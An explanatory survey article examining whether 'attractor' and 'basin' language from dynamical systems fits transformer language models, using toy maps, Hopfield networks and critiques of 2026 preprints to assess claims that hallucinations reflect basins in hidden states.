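# Attractors, basins and confident errors in transformer language models

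## What does it mean to call a model's internal state an attractor?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Before writing each token, the program converts the text so far into long lists of numbers and revises them over a few dozen stages. It then uses the last list to compute a probability for every token it could write next. The resulting text is sometimes fluent, confident and false, which researchers call hallucination.

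Dynamical systems theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what happens when a rule acts repeatedly on a state. An attractor is a state (or set of states) where many different starting points end up, and those starting points form its basin. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so the bottom is the attractor and the inside of the bowl is the basin. In 2026 several researchers applied these ideas to language models. They treat a model's lists of numbers as a point moving through a space, and they explain false answers by the location or absence of basins in that space. Most of this work consists of preprints on models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards.

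Calling an internal state an attractor implies that nearby states move toward it over time, so the claim has to specify what is moving and which axis counts as time. A plot with correct answers on the left and false ones on the right looks like two basins, but it isn't evidence of attraction because it doesn't show whether states move toward either group.

### From text to hidden states and back

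Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of layers. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) used the prompt "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" in experiments on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of 1,536 numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through the model's 28 layers.

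Each layer does two things. First, attention adds to each token's vector a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it, which is how the vector for "called" comes to carry something about Myanmar and capitals. Then a feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms each vector separately. Neither operation replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what was already there:

h → h + Δ(h)

The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. (Strictly, Δ also depends on the earlier tokens' vectors.) After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

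The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely candidates. For example, "Yangon", the former capital, might have probability 0.5 and the first fragment of "Naypyidaw", the right answer, might have 0.3. The program adds the drawn token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

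A model's hidden state can change across layers or across generated tokens. A trajectory in depth is one token's hidden state after layer 1, layer 2 and so on, within a single run of the network. A trajectory in generation is the newest token's hidden state at one chosen layer, followed as the text grows. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls the first "vertical" and the second "horizontal".

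The clocks behave differently. Depth stops after 28 ticks in this model, and every layer has its own weights, so the update rule Δ changes at each tick. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, call the dynamical framing "exact, not a metaphor", arguing that composing the layer maps produces an iterated system. That seems half right, because the layers do compose, but an iterated system in the textbook sense applies the same map at every step.

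During generation, the same network does run at every step, but the input keeps growing and each step includes a random draw. A less obvious complication is that the weights and the tokens so far fully determine every hidden state. Software usually stores earlier results to save time, but it could recompute them all from the text. So unless an experimenter alters the internals, one generation step can influence the next only through the token it produces.

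### A rule with two basins

Shrink the state to a single number h and take the update

h → h + 0.5(h − h³)

Like a transformer layer, this update adds a correction to the old state, but it uses the same rule for the correction at every step. If the state starts at 0.1, the next values are 0.150, 0.223, 0.328, 0.475, 0.659, 0.845, 0.966 and 0.998, and the ninth update gives 1.000 to three decimals. Starting at −0.1 produces the same numbers with minus signs and ends at −1.

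A fixed point is a state that the rule doesn't change. Here the correction is zero when h = h³, so the fixed points are −1, 0 and 1. The outer two are attractors. Zero isn't, because although a state at exactly 0 stays there, one at 0.000001 moves away to 1 and one at −0.000001 moves away to −1. Zero is therefore a boundary between their basins. In a space with more dimensions the boundary is a surface, which some papers call a separatrix. Every state that starts between 0 and about 1.73 ends at 1, and every state that starts between about −1.73 and 0 ends at −1. Just beyond 1.73, the correction is so large that it moves the state across zero and into the basin of −1, so even in this simple example a basin isn't just the set of states close to the attractor.

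Contraction means that one update brings two nearby states closer together. Near the attractor, the rule shrinks the gap between 0.8 and 0.9 from 0.1 to about 0.04. Near the boundary, it widens the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 from 0.1 to about 0.15. A system with two attractors must pull states apart somewhere between them, because a rule that contracted by a fixed factor everywhere would have only one fixed point.

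The same map appears in other coordinates in *Attraction and Repulsion*, a set of Stony Brook lecture notes revised in 2001. Substituting h = 2x − 1 gives x → x²(3 − 2x), with attractors at 0 and 1 and the boundary at ½. In the notes, a set is attracting if the rule maps it onto itself, states that start close enough to it stay close, and everything in some neighbourhood of it eventually approaches it. According to a footnote, a group of evolutionary biologists objected to the word "attractor" because they thought it implied a purposeful force steering evolution. The reply, which applies fairly well to language models too, was that the word only describes where typical paths go and doesn't suggest that anything in the attractor pulls them there.

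### Clusters that attract nothing

By contrast, the identity map, h → h, leaves every point where it is. Suppose a hundred points start near 1 and a hundred near −1, with neither group reaching zero. A threshold at zero separates the groups perfectly after any number of updates, but the clusters exist only because the points started there. A point at 0.7 stays at 0.7, and if someone moves it to 0.6, it stays at 0.6.

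In a language model, hidden states can fall into separate groups just because the prompts differ. Questions about real capitals and questions about an invented physics effect differ as text, so their hidden states differ from the first layer on, whatever the later layers do. Separability (how well one can tell two groups of hidden states apart) therefore doesn't require attraction.

*On the Concept of Attractor* (Milnor, 1985) found "no agreement as to the most useful definition" and proposed one based on where a randomly chosen starting point is likely to end up. Under this definition, the identity map, which leaves every point where it is, has no minimal attractor, because every attractor contains a smaller one. Another of Milnor's examples is a rule on the plane that fixes every point on a series of concentric circles shrinking toward the origin. A state that starts near the origin stays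 near it, because the circles confine it, but never reaches it. If a hidden state merely remains in some region, that is evidence only of staying nearby, which is a weaker property than being drawn in.

### Four tests

The toy maps suggest what an experimenter would have to see before the word fits:

1. Nearby states converge.
2. Small pushes fade, and the state goes back to where it was heading.
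3. Large pushes switch the outcome, and the switch comes at a threshold.
4. The effect remains when the experimenter holds the text already written fixed.

The two-basin map meets the first three requirements. If a push moves the state down by 0.9 from 1, it lands at 0.1 and returns to 1. If the push is 1.1, the state lands at −0.1 and goes to −1 instead. The identity map fails the convergence and recovery requirements.

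The threshold is trickier, because even the identity map can appear to have one. A readout might print "correct" for positive numbers and "false" for negative ones. If the state starts at 1, a push of −0.9 leaves the output at "correct", and a push of −1.1 changes it to "false". This threshold comes from the readout, since the identity map leaves the state wherever the push put it. Every language model ends in a readout that turns a vector into one token, so a flipped answer is weak evidence of basins unless small pushes also fade in the hidden states. Recovery alone isn't enough either. Repeating the rule h → h/2 undoes a push of any size, because every state goes to zero. With only one destination, the rule can't explain why some answers come out right and others wrong.

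Holding the text fixed matters because the model's output feeds back into its input. A simple program can show why. At each step, it writes the sign of h, +1 or −1, on a sheet of paper, then sets h to the last entry. If an experimenter pushes h from 1 to 0.6, it returns to 1, but a push to −0.1 sends it to −1, where it stays. The program shows convergence, recovery and a threshold, and the attraction is real, but it depends on what is written on the paper. If the experimenter fixes the written entry at +1, a push to h has no effect one step later.

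A model that has already written "Yangon" is in much the same position. Every later step has "Yangon" in its input, and training on ordinary prose is enough to make the rest of the paragraph agree with it, so the agreement doesn't require a basin in the hidden states. To test for a basin, an experimenter can disturb the internal state, force the disturbed and undisturbed runs to use identical tokens, and check whether their hidden states still diverge. This problem doesn't arise when studying how the state changes across layers, because the text is fixed during a single forward pass.

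### Hopfield's memory and its link to attention

The idea that a network could use attractors to remember goes back to the physicist John Hopfield. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) wanted a system that could find an item from a fragment of it, rather than by its address as a conventional computer does, so that "& Wannier, (1941)" would bring back a whole journal reference. His network consists of N on-off units with a connection strength between every pair. Storing a pattern strengthens the connections between units that agree in it and weakens those between units that disagree. Each unit, at random moments, adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total is above zero or off if it is below.

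With symmetric connections, each switch can only lower (or leave unchanged) a quantity that Hopfield called E by analogy with energy:

E = −½ Σ Tᵢⱼ VᵢVⱼ

Here Vᵢ is the state of unit i (0 or 1), Tᵢⱼ is the connection strength, and the sum runs over all pairs of different units. E can't fall forever, so the network settles, usually on a stored pattern if it doesn't hold too many.

In his 1982 paper, Hopfield simulated a network of 30 units with five stored patterns. When he corrupted up to five units of a stored pattern, the network reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time; with twelve wrong units, it did so about 20% of the time. From random starts, about 85% of runs ended in stored memories or their mirror images, which are also stable, and 5% ended very close to one. The remaining 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". These are the closest thing in the paper to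 a hallucination, because the network settles on a pattern nobody stored as firmly as it settles on a memory. A network of N units could store about 0.15N patterns before recall errors became severe.

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, replaced the on-off units with continuous numbers and derived a new update:

ξ_new = X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

The columns of X are the stored patterns and ξ is the current state. Xᵀξ measures how similar the state is to each pattern, softmax turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and the new state is the weighted average of the patterns. The number β sets how strongly the most similar pattern dominates. Transformer attention computes

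softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, three sets of vectors that the layer computes from the tokens, and d is the length of a key. Put the queries in the role of the state and the keys in the role of the patterns, set β to 1/√d, and this is the same operation followed by one more matrix. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) states the match for the plainest case, a single attention head whose projection matrices are all the identity.

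If the network stores two one-dimensional patterns, 1 and −1, the update reduces to ξ_new = tanh(βξ). With β = 2, a state that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, then settles near 0.96, slightly short of the stored pattern 1. With β = 0.5, every starting value converges to 0, the average of the two patterns, and the network no longer has separate memories. Ramsauer and colleagues describe both cases in general form, along with an intermediate one in which the state settles on the average of a few similar patterns.

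This history supports the claim that a language model's *facts* are attractors less than it seems to. The convergence theorem concerns repeated updates against one unchanging set of patterns, while a transformer applies the update once per layer, adds the result to the residual stream and moves on to a layer with different matrices. Ramsauer and colleagues answer that one update is typically enough when the patterns are well separated. A larger difficulty is that the patterns in a transformer's self-attention come from the other tokens in the text. The mathematics therefore describes retrieval of context information, the facts supplied in the prompt, rather than stored knowledge, the facts encoded in the weights. Liang and colleagues, for instance, place the basins of learned facts mainly in the MLP layers. Hopfield's work provides the vocabulary and a proof that such memories can exist,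 but experiments are needed to determine whether trained transformers contain them.

### Hallucination, confidence and how to measure them

A hallucination, in the broad sense, is a fluent answer that is false or that the prompt doesn't support. Individual studies use narrower definitions, so two papers could disagree about hallucination and both be right about what they measured. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, count a completion as a hallucination if it has high probability under the model but isn't the true, grounded one. Akarlar searched completions for listed right and wrong phrases and put everything else in a third category. Liang and colleagues use the word only for errors on questions about facts that the model never learned, and treat errors caused by a misleading prompt as a separate failure.

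"Confident" is worse. It can refer to the model's probabilities at a single step, to its consistency over repeated attempts, or just to an assured tone of voice. The usual measure for a single step is output entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

summed over the candidate tokens. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit; a 99-to-1 split gives about 0.08, and Liang and colleagues call a hallucination confident when its entropy is below 0.1. Akarlar, by contrast, writes of confident fabrication where all 20 samples from one prompt were hallucinations. These can come apart. A model might spread its first token over a dozen invented surnames and then finish each name with near certainty, which gives high entropy at the first token, low entropy afterwards and a different answer every time.

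The experiments repeatedly use four tools. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum with a cutoff, that researchers train to predict a property such as whether the answer is true from the model's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

AUROC is the standard score for a detector of false answers. It is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The two clusters under the identity map would score 1.0 even though their points never move, so no AUROC can show whether states converge.

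Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the model's answer. In Akarlar's version, the researcher takes two runs of the same prompt, one that ended correctly and one that ended falsely. The researcher replaces the last token's hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from the other, at a chosen layer and step, and lets the text continue. If the answer changes, the state mattered, but the patch is a single large change, so it can't show whether the effect of a small one would have faded.

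Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden states during generation, such as the difference between the average state for true answers and the average for false ones. The researcher can gradually increase the vector's strength, so steering is the more natural tool for finding a threshold.

Three accounts from 2026 explain hallucination in these terms. Cherukuri and Varshney propose that a hallucinating model's hidden states collapse, layer by layer, toward a default state like the one that near-empty prompts produce, losing information specific to the question. Akarlar proposes that the false answer has its own basin, which the model can enter by sampling a single token and which is hard to leave. Liang and colleagues propose that only learned facts have basins, so a model invents an answer when its hidden state drifts through a region with no attractor.

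## Do transformers have attractors at all?

An ordinary transformer has no attractors across its layers in the textbook sense, because it has no single rule under which a state could settle. Weaker versions may still apply. The best evidence is for regions where a hidden state can move with little effect on the model's output until it reaches an edge. When people feed a model's text back in as its next input, the loop settles into recognisable patterns, but much of that stability comes from the text and from the rule for how much of it to keep.

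### Why no state can settle

Because every layer has its own weights, a hidden state that layer 12 happened to leave unchanged would almost certainly move at layer 13. After a few dozen layers the stack ends, and the next token starts it again on a different input. (A few models do run the same block of layers many times over, and the textbook definitions suit them better.)

Treating the layers as continuous motion doesn't remove the problem. As *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) explains, the residual update h → h + f(h) resembles Euler's method, which follows a differential equation by taking short straight steps. But f is different at every layer of a trained model, so the equation changes along the way. *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) builds a theory of generation around attractors, but describes them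 as constructs inferred from how trajectories behave, "not derivable from Transformer weights". One of its checks is whether the trajectories cluster better than a shuffled baseline, but points that never move, as under an identity map, could also pass it.

States can converge on each other without a fixed point. Suppose each layer in a chain halves the state and adds its own constant, which is 1 in the first layer, −2 in the second and 3 in the third. A state that starts at 0 goes to 1, −1.5 and 2.25. One that starts at 8 goes to 5, 0.5 and 3.25. Neither settles, because the constant changes from layer to layer, but the gap between them shrinks from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. The effect of a change to either state would shrink in the same way. If some layers also drove two groups of states apart, the chain could have something like two basins, defined by which group a state ends up in at the last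 layer.

A transformer has a finite number of layers, so it matters how quickly they bring states together. If each of 28 layers halved the gap between two states, the gap would shrink by a factor of about 270 million. If each layer shrank the gap by only 2%, that would still be a contraction, but 57% of the gap would remain when the model produced its answer.

Hidden states get longer with depth, which *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) confirmed over 10 million tokens. If part of that growth is shared by all states, the cosine similarity between two states can rise even when they get no closer. Suppose every layer adds the vector (1, 1) to every state. States that start at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90° apart. After one layer they are at (2, 1) and (1, 2), 36.9° apart, and after two layers the angle is 22.6°. Cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle, rises from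 0 to 0.92, but the distance between the states stays at 1.41. Subtracting the average state at each layer before comparing, as that paper does, removes this effect.

This kind of dilution can affect the model's answer. Many models rescale the last hidden state before the readout, so a push that shrinks relative to the whole vector loses influence. But dilution affects all states alike, so it can't sort them into basins.

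### Tokens that cluster under idealised attention

The mathematical results on attraction in transformers mostly concern the tokens of one prompt drawing closer to each other. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats the tokens as interacting particles. It proves that if every layer has the same weights, the tokens tend to cluster toward particular limiting shapes as depth goes to infinity. The location of the shape depends on the initial tokens, and the kind of shape depends on the value matrix, which converts each token's vector into the content that other tokens receive.

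Two tokens on a circle show how attention can pull tokens together. Each token attends to both, using the softmax of their cosine similarities as weights, then adds the weighted average to itself and rescales to length 1. If the tokens start 60° apart, each gives the other a weight of 0.38, and one layer brings them to 39.5° apart. As they get closer they attend to each other more, and after three layers they are 11.9° apart. If the layer subtracts the weighted average instead, they end up on opposite sides of the circle after one layer, so whether they move together or apart depends on the value matrix.

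In this example the tokens converge, but no particular location attracts them. If both start 10° further round the circle, they meet 10° further round, and if only one does, they meet 5° further round, so half of that shift is permanent. For a stored fact to be an attractor, the weights would have to fix its location, and the representations of differently worded questions about Myanmar's capital would have to converge there.

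The limit of infinite depth is also a questionable guide to how a working model behaves. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), the same four researchers proved that in some regimes all the tokens merge into one cluster. A model in that state would have lost the differences between the words of its prompt. In their simulations, the tokens first spent a long time in a few separate clusters, which they wrote "seems consistent with behavior in trained models". *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) describes these intermediate arrangements as metastable, meaning they last a long time but not forever. It also shows that common ways of rescaling the vectors change how fast the tokens draw together.

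*Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) gives a condition for the clusters to stay apart. If each token is more similar to tokens in its own cluster than to tokens in any other, by a margin that doesn't vanish, attention between clusters falls off exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. This is also a minimal model without trained weights.

Training may undo some of the clustering. In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026), the weights come from optimising an objective and can differ between layers. Attention first pulls the tokens toward a clustered state, and later layers can move them out of it. The result is still mathematical, but it relaxes the assumption about weights that the original theorem relied on. The original model also simplifies attention by letting every token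 attend to every other, whereas tokens in a language model attend only to earlier ones. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) reports that later work has adapted the dynamics to that case.

These theorems meet the first of the four tests from the opening section, convergence, for tokens within one prompt of an idealised network. They don't establish that the effect of a push fades or that a threshold separates two answers. They meet the fourth test automatically, as any study of a single pass does.

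### A shared path through the layers

Experiments on trained models track one token's hidden state from layer to layer. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (*Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, 2025) split Thoreau's *Walden* into several thousand chunks of 50 tokens, ran them through GPT-2 medium, and recorded the last token's state after every layer. GPT-2 medium is a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, 24 layers and 1,024 numbers in each hidden state. The paths these states took formed a fairly tight bundle, although the chunks had little in common.

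The bundle is flatter than the space around it. When the researchers kept only the 256 most important directions after each layer, the model's next-token probabilities stayed close to the originals. The mismatch was about 10% of what they found between unrelated inputs. They could also predict a state several layers ahead by rotating and stretching the whole bundle and adding random noise. (The model itself has no noise here. The random term stands for what the simple formula misses.)

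Sarfati and colleagues found that the clusters stretched more and more after each layer, whereas they should shrink if the layers were squeezing different inputs together. The variance of the noise term grew by a factor of e^0.18 per layer, so it doubled about every four layers. This rules out reading the bundle as states converging in a basin, but the vectors could still be contracting in angle, since part of the growth presumably reflects their increasing length.

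The controls Sarfati and colleagues ran are more informative. Strings of random tokens followed a path near that of the Thoreau text, but a linear classifier could still tell the two groups apart at every layer, so the 24 layers never merged them. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the trajectories ran in nearly parallel straight lines and kept their distances. When only layers 13 to 24 were randomised, the states stopped travelling and diffused around their positions at layer 12. Training therefore creates the shared path, but each layer seems to have to keep moving the states along it. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models showed much the same pattern, apart from anomalies in the first and last layers. The study didn't perturb any states, so it didn't test for recovery or thresholds, and its evidence is slightly against convergence.

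### Moving a state and watching where it goes

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) pushed the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to new positions. They recorded the residual stream before each attention step and each MLP step, which gave 64 measurement points across the model's 32 layers. Using 1,000 Wikipedia passages, they found the two directions along which the last token's states varied most and laid a grid, typically ten points by ten, over the plane these directions define. They then prompted the model with a single line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. At a chosen layer, they replaced its hidden state with the one corresponding to a grid point, which they called "teleporting", and tracked it for the next 12 measurement points.

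The results differ between two versions of the work. In the preprint, Fernando and Guitchounts report that states recovered best when moved at layers 7, 15 and 23. States moved at layer 0 often ended up far from the undisturbed path, and layer 31 was worse still. In a shorter conference version from the same year, they write that states returned when moved at layers 0 and 7, and that the flows at later layers were systematic but didn't lead back to the original positions. In the preprint's abstract, they place the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, which fits the conference version better than it fits the preprint's own results. The finding does seem "preliminary", as they call it in the conference version.

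The test was also drastic, because each teleport erased nearly everything specific to the prompt. A grid point specifies two coordinates, and the reconstruction sets the rest of the 4,096-dimensional state to its average value. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that this may not show how a model responds to subtler changes. Layer 31 is the last, so a state moved there had almost no layers left in which to recover. And if every prompt follows much the same path in the leading directions, as the *Walden* experiment suggests, a return to that path doesn't show that the model recovered any information specific to the original prompt.

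The same preprint reports that individual coordinates of the residual stream trace loops when plotted against their own rate of change, averaging 10.74 rotations over the stack, compared with about zero when the layer order was random. It compares these loops to unstable periodic orbits. However, this kind of plot produces some rotation for any coordinate that goes up and down, because the coordinate moves right whenever its rate of change is positive and left whenever it's negative. Many of the loops also spiralled outward instead of settling. The remaining evidence partly supports the second test, recovery from a push, but it comes from one model on one prompt and conflicts on which layers show the recovery.

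### Averages that go by the name of attractors

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) make the stronger claim that the layers act as contractions toward a separate attractor for each concept. Their first example uses 28 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, seven each about Harry Potter, Narnia, Star Wars and *The Lord of the Rings*. The prompts share few words, but their hidden states form four clear groups at layer 24. Programming languages separate best at layer 19 and natural languages at layer 27.

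Chytas and Singh use "attractor" to mean a centroid, the average hidden state of a concept's prompts at one layer. To choose the layer, they take the average distance between centroids, subtract the average distance from each state to its own centroid, and pick the layer with the highest result. This measures how well the concepts' states are separated. When the best layer is in the middle of the stack, by definition no later layer separates them better, whereas states that enter a basin should stay in it.

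The contraction comes from the fitting procedure. For each concept, the researchers fit one simple map that, applied repeatedly, carries the prompts' initial states to their states at the chosen layer. They require the map to be contractive, and every such map has exactly one fixed point, so the fit would produce an attractor whatever the model was doing. Fitting a separate map for each concept also leaves out the interesting question of how the same network would send a Narnia prompt to one place and a Star Wars prompt to another.

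A more mundane explanation also fits the clusters. If every prompt about Middle-earth leads the layers to add a similar Tolkien-related vector, the states will come to point in similar directions, as in the (1, 1) example. Chytas and Singh use cosine similarity as their distance when choosing layers, so we can't use their measure to tell the two explanations apart.

The centroids are useful. Subtracting the average state for toxic text at layer 16 during generation cut a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7, though the output matched reference sentences less closely. In a test with fictional authors, blocking any response whose state came too close to an author's centroid prevented answers to more than 90% of the questions about the authors in the largest set to be forgotten. These results show that the averages carry information and that adding or subtracting them changes the text. The main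 experiments don't test recovery or thresholds, because they don't push a state slightly and check whether it returns. The distance between related prompts does drop, which suggests convergence, but dilution could also explain the drop.

### Regions where small changes hardly matter

The finding that best fits the idea of a basin comes from *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), which examines how a model's output changes when its hidden state moves. Small moves inside what the paper calls a stable region hardly change the output, but a small move at the region's boundary changes it a lot. The two-basin map from the opening section behaves the same way.

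These regions emerge during training and become sharper with further training or in larger models, so they aren't just a by-product of stacking layers. They are much bigger than the polytopes in earlier work, which are cells of the state space where a network acts as one linear function. Similar prompts tend to fall in the same region and lead to similar next-token predictions.

At the level of the output, the result appears to meet the second and third tests, since small pushes fade and larger ones switch the output at an edge. It again meets the fourth automatically. But the readout alone can produce this pattern. Suppose we take the identity map again and convert its state h into a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−10h)). Moving h from 1 to 0.6 lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.9975, while moving it from 0.1 to −0.1 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27. The probability therefore has a plateau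 with a steep edge, even though no states have converged. Ruling this out requires comparing the disturbed and undisturbed hidden states several layers later to see whether the gap between them has closed.

Even a firm result here would not settle the question about errors. The regions correspond to differences in meaning, and "Yangon" and "Naypyidaw" are close in meaning, so a model could have a large, well-defined region for capitals of Myanmar that contains both the true answer and the false one.

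### When the output becomes the input

Generating tokens one after another is closer to a textbook dynamical system than passing through the layers is. Jaca and colleagues write generation as H → F(H), where H holds the hidden states of a window of recent tokens and F is the same at every step. The fixed window keeps the state at a constant size, as the mathematics requires, but the formula leaves out the random sampling of each token.

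If a program keeps only the last 1,000 tokens and always picks the most likely next one, the text must eventually repeat, because there are only finitely many possible 1,000-token windows. But with a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of windows has about 4,700 digits, so the repetition may not start within any practical time. The repeating cycle also isn't an attractor unless other texts lead into it. Experiments are needed to show whether many texts reach a few patterns within a reasonable time.

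Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked eight models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, to paraphrase each of 1,000 English sentences, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. In each round they generated ten candidates and kept the most probable. A sentence can be reworded in a huge number of ways, but the models soon began to alternate between two groups of similar wordings, so that each version resembled the one two rounds earlier.

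To measure this, the researchers took the edit distance (the number of single-character changes, scaled to run from 0 to 1) between each version and the one two rounds before, averaged it and subtracted the result from 1. A perfect two-step cycle would score 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86, so the cycles are approximate, and looser for some models than for others. A period of two isn't surprising, because a paraphrase has to differ from its input, which makes alternating between two versions the shortest possible cycle.

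The cycle persisted when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random each round, and when they rotated between GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. This is reasonable evidence for recovery, the second test. It also counts against looking for the attractor in any one model's hidden states, because the four models don't share hidden states and only a sentence passes from one to the next. Wang and colleagues suggest that several models tend toward the same statistically favoured wordings. They also found similar cycles in other tasks whose output can be turned back into an input, such as polishing a text or translating it back and forth.

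The evidence on the first test is mixed. Each sequence settles down but keeps its own meaning, so different sentences don't converge on the same pair. The fourth test can't be met, because the text is the loop's entire state and holding it fixed would stop the loop.

### How much text it takes to move a loop

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) measured thresholds directly. The main experiments ran GPT-4o-mini in 30-step loops under three rules for building the next input. Append adds the new output to the existing text, replace keeps only the new output, and dialog adds the new output as the next turn of a conversation between two roles. At a set step, Kaplanski inserted between 5 and 400 tokens of foreign text. A separate program turned the recent text into vectors and sorted them into clusters, which the preprint calls basins. This is a looser use of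 the word, because a cluster shows only where texts finished, not what they would return to.

In the append loop, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt finished in different clusters about 35% of the time because of random sampling. Kaplanski calls this rate the stochastic floor. Inserting about 40 tokens of text from other runs of the same kind raised the rate to 50%, and with larger insertions it levelled off near 67%. Subtracting the floor leaves an effect of about 15 percentage points at 40 tokens and 32 at the largest insertion. Off-topic, encyclopedia-style text had no measurable effect at any amount. Without the undisturbed runs for comparison, 40 tokens would have looked like the height of a barrier between two basins.

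Few of the disturbed runs stayed where the insertion had sent them. About 16% jumped to a new cluster and were still in it at the end, regardless of how much text was inserted. With 400 inserted tokens, about 36% jumped and finished anywhere outside their original cluster. Most of this apparent resilience arose because the loop kept only its last 12,000 characters, so the inserted text dropped out after 10 to 15 steps. When Kaplanski kept the whole history, the share that jumped and finished outside their original cluster passed 50% at around 400 tokens and reached 75–80% by 1,500.

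The other two rules show how easily an experiment's design can create or hide a threshold. Replace loops seemed to switch almost every time, because the inserted text became the next state. When Kaplanski let the model see the insertion without storing it, switching fell to between 12% and 32%. In the dialog loop, five tokens of neutral text were enough for 62% of runs to finish elsewhere, so there was no sign of a barrier.

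Thirty steps may also be too few to tell whether a run has settled or is still drifting. With the full history, the share of runs that stayed in their new cluster fell from 51% at a dose of 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000. Most of that difference disappeared after another 50 steps, so it may not be evidence of a complicated arrangement of basins.

So the append loop passes the third test only weakly, because the effect rises gradually with dose and shows no sharp switch. Averaging over many runs could, however, hide sharp thresholds in individual runs. The loop's recovery depends on how long the program keeps the inserted text, much as with the program that reads its state from a sheet of paper. Kaplanski doesn't claim that the model has attractors "in any deeper internal sense", and the experiments couldn't have detected them because they recorded only text. They also didn't measure factual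 accuracy, so a loop that keeps repeating a false claim would count as just as stable as one that keeps repeating a true one.

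## Do correct and false answers occupy separate regions, and on which tasks?

In small models, a simple rule can separate the hidden states of correct and false answers to short factual questions almost perfectly. The same rule does much worse on summaries and popular misconceptions, and in two larger models the ranking of tasks by how well the rule works reverses. Cherukuri and Varshney reported these results in their April 2026 preprint and explained them with a theory of basins. But the theory assumes the contraction it depends on. The best scores also come from datasets whose false answers probably differ from the true ones in ways mostly unrelated to truth.

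### A default state and a ball around it

Cherukuri and Varshney average the hidden states that uninformative prompts produce at each layer into a reference state, μ. They define the basin at that layer as the ball of hidden states h with ‖h − μ‖ ≤ r, for some radius r. Because each layer has its own centre and ball, states can follow a moving centre, and the theory doesn't need a fixed point across layers.

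A layer is radially contractive if it brings every state in the ball closer to the centre by at least a fixed factor:

‖h′ − μ′‖ ≤ α‖h − μ‖, with α < 1

Here h′ and μ′ are the state and the centre one layer later. The trapping theorem follows directly. If a state is within r of the centre, one layer later it is within αr of the new centre, which is less than r, so it is still in the ball. The same argument applies at each later layer, so after k layers the state is within αᵏr of the centre. With α = 0.9, at most about 12% of the original distance remains after 20 layers.

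Cherukuri and Varshney argue that a hallucination can't be undone because the layers erase what distinguishes the question from others. That information lies in the difference between h and μ, which the layers shrink until the output hardly depends on the prompt. They also prove that small changes to a trapped state barely affect the output, but the proof assumes only that the readout is smooth, which would make correct answers equally insensitive.

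If trained models behaved this way, they would meet the first two tests from the opening section, since nearby states would converge and small perturbations would shrink. But the trapping theorem assumes contraction and derives its consequences. It doesn't show whether real layers contract around the default state, or whether they do so more for false answers than for correct ones.

### Why contraction doesn't follow from the architecture

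A second theorem tries to derive contraction from the workings of a transformer layer. The idea is that a confused model spreads its attention almost evenly over the preceding tokens, so attention adds much the same average whatever the state and stops driving states apart. The proof gives each component a Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch the gap between two states. Write L_A for attention, L_F for the MLP and L_N for normalisation, the step that rescales a vector. Then one layer multiplies the gap by at most

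α = L_N (1 + L_A + L_F)

plus a small error from attention that isn't perfectly even. The 1 comes from the residual stream, which carries the old state forward.

Cherukuri and Varshney assume that L_N is below 1, but this doesn't support their conclusion that a suitable radius and attention threshold will also bring α below 1. If L_N is 0.9 and the other two constants are 0.2, α is 1.26, and the bound allows the ball to grow. Choosing a smaller ball doesn't help much, because a function can be just as steep over a smaller region.

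More fundamentally, the proof normalises the running sum after each layer, and all the shrinking in this formula comes from that normalisation, L_N. The Llama and Qwen models in the experiments normalise only the copy of the sum that goes into attention or the MLP, then add the output to the original sum. Without the outer L_N, the bound is 1 plus a positive term, so it can't establish contraction.

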